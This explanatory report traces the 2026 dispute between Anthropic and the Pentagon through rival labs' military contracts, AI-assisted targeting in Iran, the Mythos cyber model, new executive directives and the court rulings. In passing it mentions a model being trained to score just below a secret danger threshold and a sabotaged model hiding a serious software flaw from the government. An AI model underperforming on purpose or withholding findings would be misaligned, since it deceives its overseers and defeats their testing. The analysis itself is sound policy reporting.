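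Lawyers can sometimes get around such a problem by writing the limits as things that existing law and policy already forbid, so that the company gets its limits in the contract and the Pentagon gives nothing up. This would not have worked for Anthropic's limit on surveillance, because the company objected that existing law allowed too much.

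## 2026: what the other suppliers agreed to, and the use of models in war

OpenAI took roughly this approach. The agreement it announced on the night of 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", with limits that mostly repeat existing law and Pentagon policy. Three days later the two sides added a limit on surveillance that went further.

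### What OpenAI's contract bars

OpenAI announced three red lines. The Pentagon would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes automated decisions" such as a social credit system. The first two sound like Anthropic's limits, but the contract wording OpenAI published is narrower than this summary.

Under the contract, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In practice that requirement comes from the Pentagon's own policy, so the clause adds little. The limit on high-stakes decisions applies only where the same rules require human approval. The original surveillance clause also relied on existing law to rule out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. For domestic policing, it deferred to the Posse Comitatus Act,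 an 1878 law that restricts the use of the army to enforce civilian law.

OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes to them would not loosen the limits on the Pentagon. In the published text, however, the only policy with a date is the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and the date appears in a sentence about testing. If Hegseth rewrote the rules on human control, OpenAI would have to argue that the old rules still bound the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's lawyers might well disagree.

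OpenAI therefore depends heavily on its technical safeguards, which it runs itself in the cloud. It said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" for national security work. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for unclassified Pentagon work. Both statements can be true if OpenAI does not count those guardrails as key, but outsiders cannot tell which safeguards it has kept.

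OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would do so knowing how the Pentagon had treated the last supplier that said no.

### The surveillance clause and the backlash

The wording added on 2 March prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by using personal data the Pentagon has bought. Agencies can legally buy such data, so this limit goes beyond existing law, and it covers the practice that worried Amodei most. In a memorandum of the same date, Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law as a reason to treat the company as a threat.

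The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's version easier to accept because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which lets officials describe it as a restatement of the law. The wording also leaves a gap, because an analyst who searches bulk location records for a foreign spy will process data on many Americans' movements without deliberately tracking any of them.

The Pentagon also affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement, so they would need a new one. OpenAI therefore avoids the hardest surveillance questions for now.

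OpenAI said that it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. The blogger Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, suggested that it had also been happy to leave the burden to Anthropic. The timing of OpenAI's deal looked terrible. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

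In his internal post, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Altman did not name Anthropic in reply, but said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

Amodei's criticism was fair about the weapons clause but less fair about surveillance once OpenAI had the new wording. Nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether the technical safeguards work. Altman's reply missed the point, since a company can decline a contract without abandoning any democratic norm. OpenAI did side with Anthropic by telling the government it opposed the designation, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

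Many employees of Anthropic's rivals took its side more openly. The Decoder reported that more than 100 people working on AI at Google wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits. A public letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged Google and OpenAI to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. It had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, when Engadget covered it in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. By 10 March it had nearly 900. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, arguing that punishing a leading American lab would damage the whole industry.

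### xAI and Google

xAI had signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that it had accepted "all lawful use", just as the Pentagon was looking for a possible replacement for Claude. Neither side has published the contract.

The companies' bids for other military work suggest how their attitudes differed. xAI was the only frontier lab making a full bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection.

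Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, Gemini is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon "should not" use it for either, without "appropriate human oversight and control". The clause, as The Next Web quotes it, also covers target selection, which OpenAI's published terms do not mention.

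The wording is much weaker than it looks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that it would not make such uses a breach of contract, and only expresses Google's preference against them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Read literally, the clause might not even discourage mass surveillance, as long as someone suitable oversaw it.

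Google also accepted that the agreement gives it no "right to control or veto" lawful government decisions, the kind of veto Hegseth had accused Anthropic of wanting. It agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the deal, and by early May about 1,000 had signed. They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the military used the company's models on a classified network, so the only safe course was "to reject any classified workloads". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, called it "shameful".

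Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The protest was much smaller than the one over Maven, which drew more than 4,000 signatures when Google was smaller. It also had less chance of succeeding. Layoffs had made engineers more worried about their jobs. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had also shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract. Management could also point out that its rivals had signed similar terms and that Anthropic, which had not, was in court.

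Google still avoided some military work. On the day Google confirmed the Gemini agreement, Bloomberg reported that the company had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest.

### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All agreed to "lawful operational use" on networks up to Impact Level 7, which handles top secret information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). It was unclear how many of them already had permission to operate on those networks.

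Of the eight companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the computing. TechSpot noted that Nvidia and Reflection were included partly to supply open models. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. Customers run open models such as Meta's Llama themselves, so the developer has even less control over them than Anthropic has over Claude Gov.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the agreements as "long overdue". She pointed out that much of the Pentagon's work is filling in forms and formatting talking points, and that staff who can compare several models will learn where each goes wrong. Not every classified model chooses targets, but the terms are just as important for those that do.

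| | OpenAI | Google | xAI | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Stated limits | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no autonomous weapons or high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a human | Not "intended for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | None known | None known |
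| Who enforces them | OpenAI, through its own safeguards and its right to end the contract | The Pentagon; Google must adjust its filters on request | Unknown | Unknown |
| What is public | Excerpts on OpenAI's website | Clauses that leaked to The Information | An official's confirmation of the deal | The Pentagon's press release |

Even the fullest column is uncertain. Bullock warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the parts the company chose to publish, and the May agreement may differ from the February one.

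Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July requesting the full text of all eight agreements and asking whether their terms were identical (Warren, 2026). She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic, and whether the contracts allowed incidental surveillance of Americans. Warren complained that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the phrase about lawful use.

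In late April, Congress was far from agreeing on any limits of its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). By then, American forces had been using AI to choose targets in Iran for two months.

### Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-video project that Google left. The total passed 13,000 within about a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, attributes almost all of 13,500 American strikes to Maven.

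Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven at a Palantir conference on 12 March. The system combined intelligence into one picture of the battlefield and identified which American unit was best placed to strike a given target. It then proposed ways to attack, including the direction of approach and the weapons to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officers could plan a strike in minutes, where it had once taken hours or days.

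Claude was one part of Maven, and accounts of its role differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Sources quoted by Futurism described a smaller role, helping to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". A point of interest becomes a target only after someone decides that it is worth attacking. Maven also contains much software unrelated to Anthropic, and the public evidence does not show which program produced which part of the list.

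A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that checking each one, because many people were working at once and planners had presumably prepared much of the list before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to make sure their targets were legitimate, and that mistakes would follow.

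Feldstein also thought that leaders had confused the number of strikes with progress towards winning. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the military had "mostly exhausted" its list of targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

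The school stood beside a military base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence had separated the two by 2016. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and left a note, but the people preparing the attack missed it. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators considered the missed note one of two central failures, along with the failure of computer systems to share information.

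Officials who spoke to the press disagreed about how much to blame AI. Some cited over-reliance on it, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Others called the bombing "human error", regardless of how the military had chosen the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers working from old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Specialists could have compared new satellite photographs with old ones, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked them to.

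Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By November it was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described.

These accounts can be reconciled. People let the record go out of date, and a program that relied on it could have worked as designed. But faster planning leaves less time for someone to notice that a record is old. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that would prevent civilian harm.

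A language model with access to both databases might have helped by finding the analyst's note and warning a planner. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that human operators get at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision, so that approval does not become a "rubber-stamping function". That would not have helped at Minab, where the reviewer needed a recent photograph.

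An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. Four months later, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of its investigation. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not released them on 26 November.

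### What Anthropic could find out

In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike. Amodei said he did not know, but that if it had, the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

Both answers are believable. Anthropic cannot see what anyone asks Claude on a classified network, and these officers were also using Claude through Palantir's software. Anthropic could have asked Palantir, but the Pentagon had treated Anthropic's question about the Venezuela raid as evidence of disloyalty. Even if someone with a clearance had told Amodei the answer, he might not have been free to repeat it.

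His second answer follows from how Anthropic wrote its limits. People approved the strikes in Iran, so the limit on autonomous weapons did not apply, and Anthropic never asked for a say over how carefully people approved strikes. A contract with both limits intact would therefore have permitted the use of Claude at Minab, and the Pentagon's broader terms would have made no difference to that strike.

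Anthropic's ignorance is also a problem for the Pentagon, because if Claude did misread something about the school, the engineers who could train the next version to avoid the mistake may never hear of it. Pentagon testers could describe the fault to them without revealing the operation, but only if the Pentagon's own investigators had looked for one. OpenAI's cleared engineers might be able to see more under the arrangement the company announced in February. Google's employees had no such reassurance when they wrote to Pichai, and Minab is an example of what they feared.

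## April to September 2026: Mythos, the June directives and a divided government

Anthropic sued the government in March 2026. That month it was also warning officials about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, less than six weeks after President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives to warn them about it. Several large banks began testing Mythos at the two officials' urging. A week later Bloomberg reported that the Treasury, which had been among the first agencies to give up Claude, wanted access too.

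Agencies could replace Claude with another chatbot for most office work, but in April they had no obvious substitute for Mythos. They also had reason to hurry, because the owner of a program can fix only the flaws it knows about, so whoever searches first has an advantage. Officials feared that criminals or hostile states would use such models against banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

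### What Mythos could do

Anthropic said that in its own tests Mythos had found vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Some of the evidence was weaker than the publicity suggested. In one test, Mythos ran code of its choice in 72.4 per cent of attempts on software from the Firefox browser. Nearly all of these successes relied on the same two bugs, and without them the rate was below 5 per cent. The test used an imitation of Firefox with some protections removed, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found the bugs. Other researchers gave eight open models one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and all eight identified it.

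Outsiders had more impressive results. Britain's AI Security Institute ranked Mythos first among the models it tried on a simulated network. Mozilla said two weeks after the announcement that it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the real Firefox browser. Mozilla's count is probably the best evidence from those first weeks, because its engineers had to understand each flaw well enough to fix it. Officials were right to take Mythos seriously, though Anthropic may have exaggerated how far ahead it was.

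Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave access to more than 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. On the day of the announcement, a few people in a private online chat group got into Mythos without authorisation. Anthropic later expanded the programme to about 200 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare.

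Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. By May the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. In September the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that people had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos had discovered.

Glasswing also meant that Anthropic, a private company, chose which banks and water suppliers could use the best available defence. Officials had no formal say in the selection, and the president had just called the company "RADICAL LEFT". Anthropic and the White House met to discuss Mythos in mid-April. On 19 April, Axios reported that the NSA was already using it, although the NSA's parent department, the Pentagon, still treated Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

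Anthropic's Pentagon terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the NSA could gain a lot from using Mythos for both attack and defence without reopening the argument about weapons and surveillance.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May, but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed an order privately on 2 June. BGR called it a scaled-back version, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both describe it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Sacks therefore seems to have delayed the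 order more than he changed it.

The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold. The definition concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at attacking computers would not qualify.

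Trump gave several agencies, including the NSA and the Treasury, 60 days to develop classified tests and set the threshold. The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Less than two years earlier, Biden had made NIST's AI Safety Institute the labs' main contact for safety testing.

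The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, so it is a sensible judge of whether a model is dangerous. But it could also use the models it tests. Because the NSA breaks into foreign computers, it might prefer to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret, while the company that sells the software would want to fix it. Trump required rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but left officials and developers to write them.

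In outline, a participating lab would ask the government, while still developing a model, whether the model is likely to be covered. If so, the lab could give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners". The lab and the government would choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might use its early access to find and repair weaknesses in its control software. The lab could then release the model more widely whenever it chose.

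Trump's wording gives the government its 30 days before the partners get access, although press reports often described the period as a review before public release. The arrangement is much like Project Glasswing, except that the government gets access first and helps to choose the other users. There is no published standard for choosing them, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* pointed out that the order contains no selection criteria. This could matter a great deal to a security company whose competitor gets a new model first.

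Labs can refuse to participate, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or any other approval for new models. Ropes & Gray nevertheless called the arrangement a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". The Commerce Department soon gave the labs a reason to participate.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected customers and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. In response, Anthropic disabled both for everyone. It began restoring Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

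Trump's order had not created or removed this power. A lab could still decline to show the government its next model, but it now knew that officials could take the model off the market after release. Cooperation under those conditions is a weak sign that a lab shares the government's goals.

### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The tests and threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but an official told Axios that the White House would not publicise something for that reason alone.

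Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, but secrecy is harder to defend for rules about confidentiality and intellectual property. Companies not involved in the drafting also need to know what they would be agreeing to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented on a draft, so Anthropic was helping to shape the government's rules for dangerous models even though the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk.

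### Gold Eagle

Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July, with help from the NSA and CISA. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). That was 12 days after the deadline, although the work may have started on time. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of vulnerabilities and deciding which were most urgent.

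Officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to develop a platform where companies and open-source developers can report flaws that AI tools have found. The clearinghouse is supposed to confirm that each flaw is real, rank it and help distribute a fix. It also coordinates scanning so that organisations don't search the same program several times while leaving others unchecked.

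CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* gives the example of Log4j, a small open-source logging tool used in a huge number of other products. When hackers exploited a flaw in it in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software. AI could produce many more such emergencies, and some false alarms. Mythos rated about 90 per cent of the flaws it found as highly severe, but the software's maintainers put the figure closer to 60 per cent. Volunteer maintainers with little time need someone to sort the reports for them.

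A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use Mythos. The Pentagon also takes part in the clearinghouse, and Pete Hegseth praised it for using frontier AI "alongside top American innovators". He did not name the innovators, but they included Anthropic, which he had accused of "arrogance and betrayal" in February.

### The national security memorandum

On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI, replacing Biden's of October 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) begins with a complaint that earlier administrations had fostered "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Claude had reached classified networks in Biden's last months in office, but the Pentagon continued to rely on it throughout Trump's first year back.

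Trump wanted national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay". He gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers. The director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, had to submit standard methods for testing models by the same date. Other officials were to plan secure computing centres and a range for testing AI in national security work.

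He also wanted closer ties with the labs. Agencies were to help "willing" companies protect their models, including by sharing intelligence, vetting employees and improving data-centre security. He named malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on a better model's answers, as one danger. A new reserve of outside AI specialists would help the government when needed. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) asked whether companies would come to see joining the reserve as an expected part of doing business with the Pentagon.

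Under the strictest demand on suppliers, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a model the government depends on, block its use or materially change it without official knowledge and approval. Claude Gov already met much of this requirement because Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. OpenAI's plan to run its model in the cloud and update the safeguards itself is harder to reconcile with the requirement, unless the Pentagon approves each important update or the contract forbids OpenAI from taking any of these steps on its own.

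Trump's rule also did not address interruptions caused by the government. A week after he issued the memorandum, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's restrictions.

### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

Trump barred national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban sounds like one of Anthropic's limits but adds little to existing law. If an agency may legally buy Americans' location records and search them without AI, the memorandum does not stop it from using a model to search them all. The memorandum also made commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, which might help after an abuse. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration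 of "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Klare (2026) was more positive in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reading the order and memorandum together as a retreat from Trump's earlier hands-off policy. He attributed the change partly to Mythos and partly to the quarrel with Anthropic. He is persuasive about the executive order, which set up a way for the government to examine dangerous models. But the memorandum, though it required careful testing, put few new limits on how the government could use models, and much of its caution was directed at suppliers that might withhold or alter them.

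Trump also ordered Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. The directive, last revised in 2023, covers the approval and use of weapons such as guided missiles and drones but has no specific testing procedures for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

There was a reasonable case for revising it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticized the use of "autonomous weapons" to mean several different things and suggested tighter definitions. Clearer terms could have helped Amodei and Michael, who had spent three months arguing about autonomous weapons. But a hurried revision could weaken the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June with concerns about any update that reduced testing or commanders' ability to exercise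 judgment over the use of force. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks to American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026).

A new directive could also start an argument about what OpenAI's contract forbids, because the company's limit on autonomous weapons depends on Pentagon policy.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by the 3 September deadline. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check whether many of the other deadlines were met. For example, Trump ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days and allowed officials to withhold the testing methods from the public.

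### Ending contracts, with exceptions

The memorandum also told agencies to end contracts with companies that had "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies could do so "for default", meaning the company had failed to meet its obligations, or "for convenience", which lets the government leave a contract without proving fault. The rule covers subcontractors, so a lab cannot avoid it by selling through Palantir.

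Crowell & Moring thought the target was companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". Officials very probably had such companies in mind three months after the break with Anthropic, but the wording is less clear. Trump objected to a company being able to disable a model, and Anthropic's usage policy did not give the company that ability. A company's lawyers could also argue that one refusal, even a famous one, is not a repeated pattern. Few suppliers would want to test that argument when the government could end the contract for convenience anyway.

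Agencies can keep working with an offending company for up to a year at a time where national security requires it. The permitted reasons include urgent operations, testing a model and sharing intelligence about threats. An agency head must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The permitted reasons match the ways agencies might have wanted to use Mythos, so Trump had made it easier both to punish a company like Anthropic and to keep working with it.

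### Lutnick and Michael disagree

By September two senior officials were publicly contradicting each other about Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Axios in an interview published on 2 September, "We trust Anthropic." He said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side".

Emil Michael replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its suppliers, according to Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. A California judge had struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations a week earlier, but the other was still before an appeals court in Washington.

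Lutnick and Michael were partly talking about different things. Lutnick was saying whether he trusted the company, and Michael was stating its legal position at the Pentagon. But their departments also wanted different things. Commerce tests models and controls exports, so it needs labs that will answer its questions and follow its restrictions. Anthropic had disabled its two newest models when Commerce told it to block foreigners from using them. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept any lawful use, which Anthropic still had not agreed to do.

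Personalities may have made some difference. Anthropic had been giving Tom Brown, a co-founder, a larger role in its dealings with the White House after Amodei's relations with officials soured. A new negotiator could improve relations more easily than he could change Anthropic's limits, which may be why the company made more progress with Commerce than with Hegseth's department.

An official could defend the government's behaviour by arguing that a buyer can reasonably trust a supplier with one job but not another. If Mythos reports a flaw in a browser, an engineer can check the report before anyone acts on it, but a mistake in choosing a military target may be impossible to undo. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor.

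This is a good defence of a narrow decision not to use Claude in combat. It does not justify Trump's February order that civilian agencies stop using Claude altogether. It also doesn't fit the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the government's continuing talks about Mythos as evidence that this fear was not genuine. Anyone who expected sabotage would be especially wary of Mythos, because a sabotaged version could report many minor flaws in the government's software and omit a serious one.

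## March to October 2026: two courts rule on the blacklisting

Pete Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the exclusions in two courts on 9 March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that the government had acted illegally, but the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled in September that the Pentagon had acted legally. Both rulings can apply because they cover different measures. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere. Civilian agencies cannot carry out President Trump's order to abandon Anthropic.

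### Two laws against sabotage

The San Francisco case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress passed it in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to Lawfare. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as computers for intelligence work or for commanding troops. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage one of these systems, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or subvert it in some other way.

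Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Nobody has to warn the supplier, presumably because Congress was thinking of foreign spies.

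The Washington case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security that the legal blog Notice & Comment described as rarely used. It is broader than the statute behind the other designation, because the risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary, and can involve more kinds of interference, such as manipulating a product's design. An agency normally has to notify the supplier and let it respond, but can act first if national security is urgently at stake. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the appeals court in Washington, as Lawfare explained, which is why Anthropic could not challenge both designations before Lin.

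The Pentagon claimed urgency, but Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive Hegseth's formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

### The March injunction

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while her case continued. She thought they went much further than the danger the government described could justify. She gave two examples in her opinion, which *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces. Under Trump's order, the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website. Under Hegseth's post of 27 February, a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

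Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, a commentary by lawyers, reports that she also called Trump's order "a permanent debarment" that gave Anthropic no hearing before or afterwards. Debarment is the government's usual way of banning a dishonest or incompetent contractor, and it normally comes with notice and a chance to reply.

The injunction allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and switch to other suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. Lin refused to pause her own case, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*.

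### Punishment for speaking

In her judgment of 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if the company had kept quiet.

Lin drew much of her evidence from Emil Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

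The government's lawyers replied that the real reason was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms. But they also argued that the company might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin pointed out that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the blacklisting by accepting Hegseth's terms before the deadline.

Her reading of the insults is more debatable. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took this to mean public pressure. But Trump's sentence also accuses the company of trying to force the Pentagon "to obey their Terms of Service", which is a complaint about the contract. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because he listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a separate reason.

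The government also argued that it was acting as a customer. Courts give public bodies some freedom to respond to what their employees and contractors say, weighing the speech against the body's need to do its work. Lin held that this more lenient test covers ending or refusing a contract, but not a government-wide ban combined with a boycott by private companies. She thought Anthropic would win even under the lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

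### No warning, and the wrong official

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to hear a company's objections before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for contracts. Lin relied partly on a ruling the Washington appeals court had made nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The judges held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before applying the label.

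Advance warning could have helped Anthropic address Michael's main fear, which was that the company could shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic could have explained that it had no such access, but it did not see his reasoning until after it had sued.

Hegseth had also skipped steps in the 2011 law. He stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record suggested that anyone had considered them, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss them. Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, although the regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He said his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulations. Michael was also negotiating with Anthropic at the time, so the Pentagon lost the chance to get a more independent opinion.

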